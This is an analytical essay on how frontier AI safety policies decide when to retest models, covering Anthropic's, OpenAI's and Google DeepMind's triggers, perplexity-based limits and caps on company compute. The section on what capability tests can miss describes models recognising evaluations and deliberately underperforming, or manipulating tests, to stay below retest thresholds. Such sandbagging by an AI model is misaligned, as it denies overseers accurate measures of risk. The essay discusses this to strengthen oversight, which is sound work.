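Effective compute combines the FLOP used in training with improvements in method. It has risen by a factor of K if a pretrained model does the relevant tasks as well as the baseline model would have done with K times its training compute. This is close to the compute-equivalent gain, a measure proposed by Davidson and colleagues in a paper the policy links to. If a new model uses twice the FLOP of the old one, and better data is equivalent to another doubling, effective compute has risen fourfold and the model needs a full test. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods alone would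 raise effective compute fourfold in about nine months (ln 4 / ln 6 = 0.77 years).

The second condition uses calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure what fine-tuning and similar work added. The condition also covers prompting and agent scaffolds, so a step like company F's could count towards a retest.

Estimates in an appendix to the policy allow a rough comparison of the two conditions. Anthropic estimated that frontier training compute had been growing 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 a year, and that post-training improvements contributed a factor of 3 a year, though it called the last figure informal. The first two multiply to about 12 a year, which would trigger the fourfold condition in just under seven months. Six months of post-training improvements would amount to a factor of only √3, or about 1.7. By Anthropic's figures,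 then, the time limit was much stricter, since post-training improvements alone would have taken 15 months to reach a factor of four.

Those are averages, however, and a fixed retesting schedule doesn't account for a month of unusually fast progress. Most of the year's improvement in mathematics came with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released about a month after V3. If DeepSeek had fully tested V3 and then waited six months to test again, the second test would have come about five months after R1-Zero's release.

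The policy also allowed some delay. Anthropic promised to run preliminary assessments "routinely" but set no schedule, and it aimed to finish the full test within about a month of a trigger. The first version, from September 2023, had allowed only three months of fine-tuning between tests. Anthropic doubled this interval because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

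### Measuring from the last full test

The 2024 policy compared each model with the last one Anthropic had fully tested. The table shows why this matters. It assumes five successive versions of a model, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, and no full test after the first.

| Version | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully tested model |
|---|---:|---:|
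| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.6 |

A developer who compares each version only with the previous one never sees a fourfold gain, however long the series continues. Measured from the last full test, the fourth version exceeds that threshold. The same failure can occur with steps of almost any size below fourfold. Five steps of 3.9 times each would multiply effective compute by about 900, yet a developer comparing each version with the previous one would not have to run a full test.

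Even with the right reference point, a model can be well past the fourfold limit by the time it is tested, at 5.1 times instead of 4 in this example. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer to keep tested models a safe distance from a dangerous ability, which would have been just enough here. The 2024 version dropped the number on the grounds that nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be, but it let the officer in charge of the policy set a limit below fourfold for a model just short of a dangerous ability. That is sensible, because a fourfold gain is much more worrying for such a model than for one far from that point.

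Comparing abilities also avoids the problem of shared ancestors. A developer that merges two models only has to test the result against the last fully tested model, however the two parents were related. But the comparison can miss a gain in one field if the developer averages over several fields. The jump in SWE-2.1's hacking score, for example, might have had little effect on a measure dominated by science and ordinary coding.

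### What Anthropic changed in 2026

The fourfold rule survived two small revisions in 2025 and disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis in two cases:

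- It releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than all of those. It then has 30 days.

The second case matters because a company may never sell its best model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

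Neither effective compute nor months of fine-tuning triggers a test any more. Effective compute is now used to describe how fast AI is advancing. In a footnote's example, it rises ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year with twice the normal progress.

The reference point has also become easier to reset. In 2024 only a comprehensive assessment could reset it. Under version 3.4, any public analysis of the relevant risks does so, including one in a system card, the document that companies publish about a new model's tests. If each of the five versions in the table came with such a card, each would become the reference for the next, and perhaps none would be "significantly more capable" than the last. The trigger itself therefore does not guarantee a thorough test after a given amount of change. This gap is less serious because every version would have had some analysis, and the regular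 reports would cover any versions still on offer.

The consequences of a bad result are weaker too. Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and add protections or restrict the model. The 2026 version requires Anthropic to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic argues that the world may be less safe if one company stops while others continue, and it no longer promises to meet its strictest recommendations alone.

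### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved from numerical triggers to judgement in much the same way. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Measured from the last full test, the series in the table would have met OpenAI's trigger at the second version, Anthropic's at the fourth and Google DeepMind's at the fifth.

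OpenAI's April 2025 revision instead covers every new frontier model it plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly more capable. It also covers changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as releasing its parameters, if those changes make the earlier report out of date. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Criteria such as "unexpectedly" and "material" can cover a small training step with a large effect, which a fixed multiple of compute might not. However, the company decides what counts as large and which baseline to use.

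Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice have to update their risk assessment if a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute. If the change is deliberate, the company has to finish the update before offering the changed model. For its most capable models, it also has to send the Commission an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or an exception applies. The code is one of the few rules in Europe under which adding a scaffold could lead to a new assessment of the model.

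Companies can skip some of this work for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher than this reference model on quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and must raise no new kinds of risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, so a company can't use each slightly improved model as the reference for the next, which is the failure shown in the middle column of the table.

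### The worked chain under a retesting rule

Suppose A fully tests its model before releasing it, and each of the five later companies, B through F, improves the model it receives by a factor of 1.5. The gains are the same as in the table, with B as version 1 and F as version 5. If one company had taken every step, it would have had to run a new full test at E's distillation, when the gain since A's test reached a factor of 5.1.

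With six companies, none has to retest, because each uses only the model it downloaded as its baseline and sees an improvement of 1.5. The time limit fails in the same way. If every step takes two months, D finishes six months after A's release but has worked for only two months.

The chain's total compute would not work as a substitute, because it grows only from 6.0 to 11.0 units, a factor of 1.8. A rule requiring a retest after a fourfold rise in FLOP would never apply to this chain, even if every company knew the whole lineage.

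In principle, there is a fairly simple fix: A could publish its test results with the model, and every later company could compare its own model with those results. E would then find the 5.1-fold gain without knowing anything about B, C or D, which is much easier than keeping a complete list of ancestors. However, E would have to run the same tests in the same way, and a developer may be unwilling to publish tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for example, kept its list of worrying weapons-related abilities confidential in 2024. Published tests can also end up in training data, which can raise models' scores without making them more capable.

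Alternatively, A could allow for the later steps in advance. The 2024 policy similarly required a comprehensive assessment to allow for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to a stolen model. With an open-weight model, a group could make such improvements without stealing it. A would have to foresee a gain of 7.6 from five companies it may never have heard of, and Anthropic admitted that estimating such effects was very difficult even for its own models.

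### A limit based on perplexity

A developer can avoid choosing a reference model by setting an absolute limit on capability. If everyone has to stop at a certain level, the limit applies whether a model reaches it in small steps or large ones. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits of this kind and suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a text has N tokens and the model gives each actual token xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ), the log-perplexity is

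L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ),

and the perplexity is e^L. At a log-perplexity of 0.70, the perplexity is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the pretraining loss in scaling laws.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that an AI model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, while other methods mostly harness that intelligence. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only after meeting a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

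OpenAI's data suggest that models would reach such limits quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these data for the research group METR, covering 13 models tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a model 11 months at the old rate and about six and a half weeks at the new one, so a model retested every six months could pass through the whole range between two tests.

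On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman broadened the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the proposal's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer has to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman don't specify where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

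### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, developers can game it, and using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

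The first drawback of pretraining loss is that developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used to show the effect in OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number.

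| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet their scores differ by 22 points. Epoch AI found that the best models without long reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, a pace at which 22 points would take more than three and a half years. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

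These figures are strong evidence that a large gain doesn't require a low loss. The cause of the gain is less clear, since some of the difference comes from the extra inference compute o1 and o3 use to reason for much longer before they answer. A loss limit would miss the gain whether it came from training or from inference compute. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

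Base-model loss would also miss most of the steps in the worked chain. B's further training would probably lower the loss if B trained on general text. C's reinforcement learning and F's scaffold would not change it, although better scaffolds alone have raised a model's score on software tasks from 20% to 50%. After D's merge, it is no longer obvious which model is the base model to measure.

A loss limit on the first large training step could also encourage companies to add many later ones. A developer close to the limit could keep its base model small and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be less safe.

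Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because it is an average per token, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56, and the second appears much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this effect, but the companies would still need to agree on a text, which would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it. For now, each company uses its own data, so only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable.

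A simple per-token limit would therefore restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, which gives Kaplan a reason to dislike it. But the strongest evidence in the argument comes from OpenAI's models, and Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would reflect C's reinforcement learning and, if the testers used good software, F's scaffold. It would be available later than a loss figure, which a developer can track during pre-training and use to forecast how strong the model will be.

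### What capability tests can miss

A retesting rule can fail if its tests understate what a model can do. Testers who use poor prompts or basic software will find less ability than a determined user would. The 2024 policy tried to prevent this by requiring tests on versions without safety training, with the fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. This standard rises over time, which complicates any retesting rule. A model that passed a full test in January may be more dangerous in June because somebody has written better software for it, even if its developer has changed nothing.

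Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and of training as perplexity falls, and the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse. Anthropic's 2026 policy also warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model deliberately did badly, its measured gain since the last full test could stay below any threshold for retesting. Perplexity has an advantage here because it is calculated from a base model's predictions of ordinary text, which gives the model no obvious task to fail.

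Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, and the practical maximum is about 93% because some questions contain errors. A rule requiring a retest after a five-point rise would have worked well up to GPT-4 but rarely applied afterward, although models kept improving. Newer tests have the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR study, found in November that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

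Full tests are expensive, which is why Anthropic gave up its three-month interval. A large company can spread that cost over many customers. In the worked chain, E spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP on its distillation, or about $350,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Serious tests for weapons and hacking abilities could add a large fraction of that amount. A trigger based on accumulated change would spare B, C and D this cost and put all of it on E, whose own step was no larger than theirs.

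Outsiders also have to trust the company's measurements, including its choice of which earlier model to use as the baseline. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. These evaluators could check whether Anthropic had chosen the right baseline. Checking a chain of six separate companies would require evaluators who could see all six companies' tests.

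## Counting a whole company's compute

Applying any of the rules above requires deciding which model a computation belongs to, or which earlier model to compare a new one with. Other proposals avoid both decisions by measuring the whole company. Casper and colleagues would count everything in one project, while these proposals count everything a company runs, spends or earns. It makes no difference whether a training run made a new model, improved an old one or failed.

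### Limiting the share of compute that improves AI

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to deliberately slow frontier development, which it calls pacing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing, publish how it is divided among uses, and move much of it away from making AI more capable.

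The log lists every job and its GPU-hours. For research jobs, it records the owner, the chips, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For answers to customers, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the answers are used in training. Monitoring and internal use of models have their own entries. The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit and classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand.

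Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training better models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Their example shows the percentages before and after a company shifts its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
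| Capabilities research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers, with answers used for training | 2 | 1 |
| Serving customers, other | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research and development, such as safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Most of those 46 points go to customers.

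The company would publish these figures about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A disguised project that used 1% of the compute in that group would have a 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, chance of appearing in one report. Over six reports the chance would be 84%, though the auditor would still have to recognize it as capabilities work despite the company's description. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method could verify a slowdown if a company were determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% could actually be at 21%.

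There are two reasons to have a company log all its compute use, rather than have a regulator check only the large training runs. First, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if only training runs are delayed, better methods accumulate unused and progress jumps when the runs resume. Second, the log covers work that training totals omit. For example, a company searching for better agent software, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, would have to log the search as capabilities work.

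### How much a cap would slow progress

On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

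A formula used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough idea of the effect. It makes the pace of software progress proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45,

where L is research labor, human or AI, and R is research compute. Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the compute. If labor stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.30^0.45, or about 58% of its old pace. But AI researchers run on compute too, and the cap covers it. If all labor fell by the same proportion, the pace would drop to 30%. The answer is probably somewhere in between, since a cap on compute doesn't remove any human researchers.

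However, the cap limits the share of compute used for capabilities work, not the amount, so a company whose total compute grew 3.3-fold could do as much of that work at 20% as it had done at 66%. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute, which would not loosen as the company's compute grew.

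A cap also gives companies a reason to favor training steps that add a lot of capability for little compute, such as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The experiments needed to find such methods count toward the cap, which provides some protection, but a company that copies a published method can skip most of those experiments.

Capabilities research is also not obviously the right place to get compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking compute from customers. In the model's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The result depends on assumed figures, but it makes Dean and Larsen's example look odd, because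 customers get most of the freed compute in that example.

Another worry is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones did not. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would limit the disadvantage in another way, by shifting resources only after automated AI research passes a specified risk threshold.

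### What counts as capabilities work

Companies under a cap would have a strong incentive to relabel their research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still slows progress when companies do this, and on which reasonable experts mostly agree. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both aims, but they allow exclusions so that companies could use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. The exclusions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", and they would drop either if it proved too hard to judge.

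They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. A company can live with losing some compute for a borderline safety project, but a loophole could take in more and more of its research. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. For the steps in the worked chain, these principles would probably give the following results:

| Step | Probable treatment | What the total could miss |
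|---|---|---|
| Further training and fine-tuning | Capabilities, unless narrowly for safety or one product | General gains from supposedly narrow work |
| Reinforcement learning | Capabilities, including the attempts a model generates | Little |
| Merging | Capabilities, but almost no compute apart from testing | Almost the whole gain |
| Distillation | Capabilities for the student's training | The teacher's training and answers, if another company supplies them |
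| Scaffolding | Capabilities if it helps AI research or is general; perhaps product work otherwise | Gains from cheap software or from more compute per customer answer |

Ignoring work that uses little compute makes sense when counting a whole company's compute, because most of it goes into large jobs. It works less well for a long chain of small training steps, where a merge or a scaffold can matter a lot while using almost no compute.

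The product exclusion could leave out much more compute. Cursor could describe Composer as a narrow coding product, but better coding is one of the main ways AI speeds up AI research. Westover and Sheffield prefer false positives, so their approach should count that training. Otherwise, the capabilities total would leave out all of Cursor's own training for Composer 2.

An earlier plan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is meant to avoid the need to judge what counts as safety research. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company could still use the 25% for capabilities research, but it would have to fund all of that research and share the results with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments,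 which would make the safety work less relevant. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data, so a company covered by the plan could not use a commercial teacher for E's distillation step.

### Tests based on spending or revenue

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes using companies' spending to decide which of them have duties. Its sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The paper compares this approach with banking regulation, since a change in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

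A covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or offering. Between these reports, it would also report big decisions, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new scaffold. The boundaries between models would have no legal significance under such a law, which would remove the EU's problem of deciding which model is the original, at least within one company. Research spending also includes failed runs and experiments, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to change more slowly than training methods do.

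Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the test could miss dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier. If many companies could build models that helped people make biological weapons, covering only the biggest spenders would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't have a very good answer to this problem, but they suggest using AI to strengthen critical infrastructure and think large developers would need special rules anyway.

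Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, prefer revenue because costs are hard to assign when several developers build on each other's work. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million pre-training, the first developer's cost could be counted as $10 million or $50 million. Their best example is the version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that all the research behind it cost close to $1 billion. The token counts and prices used earlier put the run closer to $2,500 to $3,800, but this hardly affects the argument.

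Revenue is easier to measure, and a company that has it can afford lawyers and auditors. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a developer can spend heavily for years before it earns much, keep its best model for internal use, or give the parameters away. The choice of threshold also matters. The proposals Appenzeller and Perault discuss range from $5 million to $550 billion, and they object to the lowest because it would cover many startups. They wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and benefits if those startups escape regulation. Still, their point about assigning costs is sound, and the worked chain has that problem. California, New York and Illinois already use revenue to limit their heaviest duties to large developers, but they apply a compute test first.

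### One company or six

If one company takes every step in the worked chain, its log contains 10.9 of the European version's 11.0 units, plus any experiments. The other 0.1 went into running E's teacher, which belongs to somebody else. If the company has 50 units of compute a year for all purposes, a 20% cap allows it 10 units of capabilities work, so the chain takes more than a year. Dividing the work into 60 steps instead of six would not make it faster. A company with 100 units a year could finish in under seven months, because the cap limits how fast a company can work but doesn't set a maximum for any model.

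The spending test gives a less reassuring result. The table shows training costs in millions of dollars, calculated at Heim and Koessler's rates. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of development costs come before the final run, so the last column multiplies the training cost by ten. The table omits F because it trains nothing.

| Company | European version | US version | US version with other research |
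|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4.2 | 42 | 420 |
| B | 1.1 | 10.5 | 105 |
| C | 1.3 | 12.6 | 126 |
| D | 0.8 | 8.4 | 84 |
| E | 0.4 | 3.5 | 35 |
| One company doing all the steps | 7.7 | 77 | 770 |

One company could build the whole American chain and stay under the sample law's $1 billion limit, unless it had other large projects. It could also spread the work over several years, since the limit applies to each calendar year separately. A $500 million limit would cover the single company but none of the six. To cover D, whose merge takes the chain over the compute threshold, the limit would have to be below $84 million, which would also cover many startups with ordinary models.

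A limit on the capabilities share would work badly for small companies. B uses 1.5 units for training in the European version. To keep that within 20% of its compute, it would need 7.5 units in total and enough customers to use most of the other 6. A startup with no customers could hardly train anything. A workable limit therefore needs an exemption for small companies, and all six companies might qualify for it.

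### Affiliates, partners and cloud accounts

The easiest case to fix is a parent company that puts each step in a different subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can look past a company's separate legal identity, labor law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. A statute could add together the compute and spending of all companies under common control, whereas SB 53 adds up only their revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect few companies to be at the frontier, so it would be easy to notice if one of them suddenly divided its research among several new companies.

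None of this covers six companies with different owners that never planned the chain. A law could also treat contractual partners as one developer. This might work for Moonshot and Cursor, since a regulator could ask to see their commercial agreement. But an open-weight license is available to everyone. If accepting it made someone a partner, a student who downloaded A's model would share A's compute total. A narrower test could require exclusive access, joint planning or payment linked to the finished model. C, which downloads B's model without telling B, would meet none of these.

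Cloud providers could add up what each customer uses, since they already know who pays, which chips the customer rents and for how long. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in training V3, the European chain would take about 5 million GPU-hours for A, 1.25 million for B, 1.5 million for C, 1 million for D and 330,000 for E's own training. B's share equals about 570 chips running for three months, which would be hard to overlook on a bill. If providers reported every customer above 500,000 GPU-hours a year, the list would include A, B, C and D but not E. It would also include businesses that only run chatbots.

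A provider can't see chips that a customer owns or rents elsewhere. It may be able to guess from usage patterns whether a customer is training a model, but it normally needs access to the code or data to know what the job is for. Combining bills from several providers would help only if the providers could tell which accounts belonged to the same customer. Identity checks would have to be strict, because customers can use fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic found in the distillation campaigns against Claude.

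Purchases of AI services are even harder to add up. When E buys answers from its teacher, the teacher's developer logs the work as serving customers, although E uses the answers for capabilities research. The developer can count E's tokens but can't tell from the count what E does with them. Lifland raises the same problem for companies that use competitors' models in their own research.

Even with perfect records of every account, the regulator would still have separate totals for A, B, C, D and E. To tell that these totals belonged together, it would need to know that B had started from A's model and C from B's.
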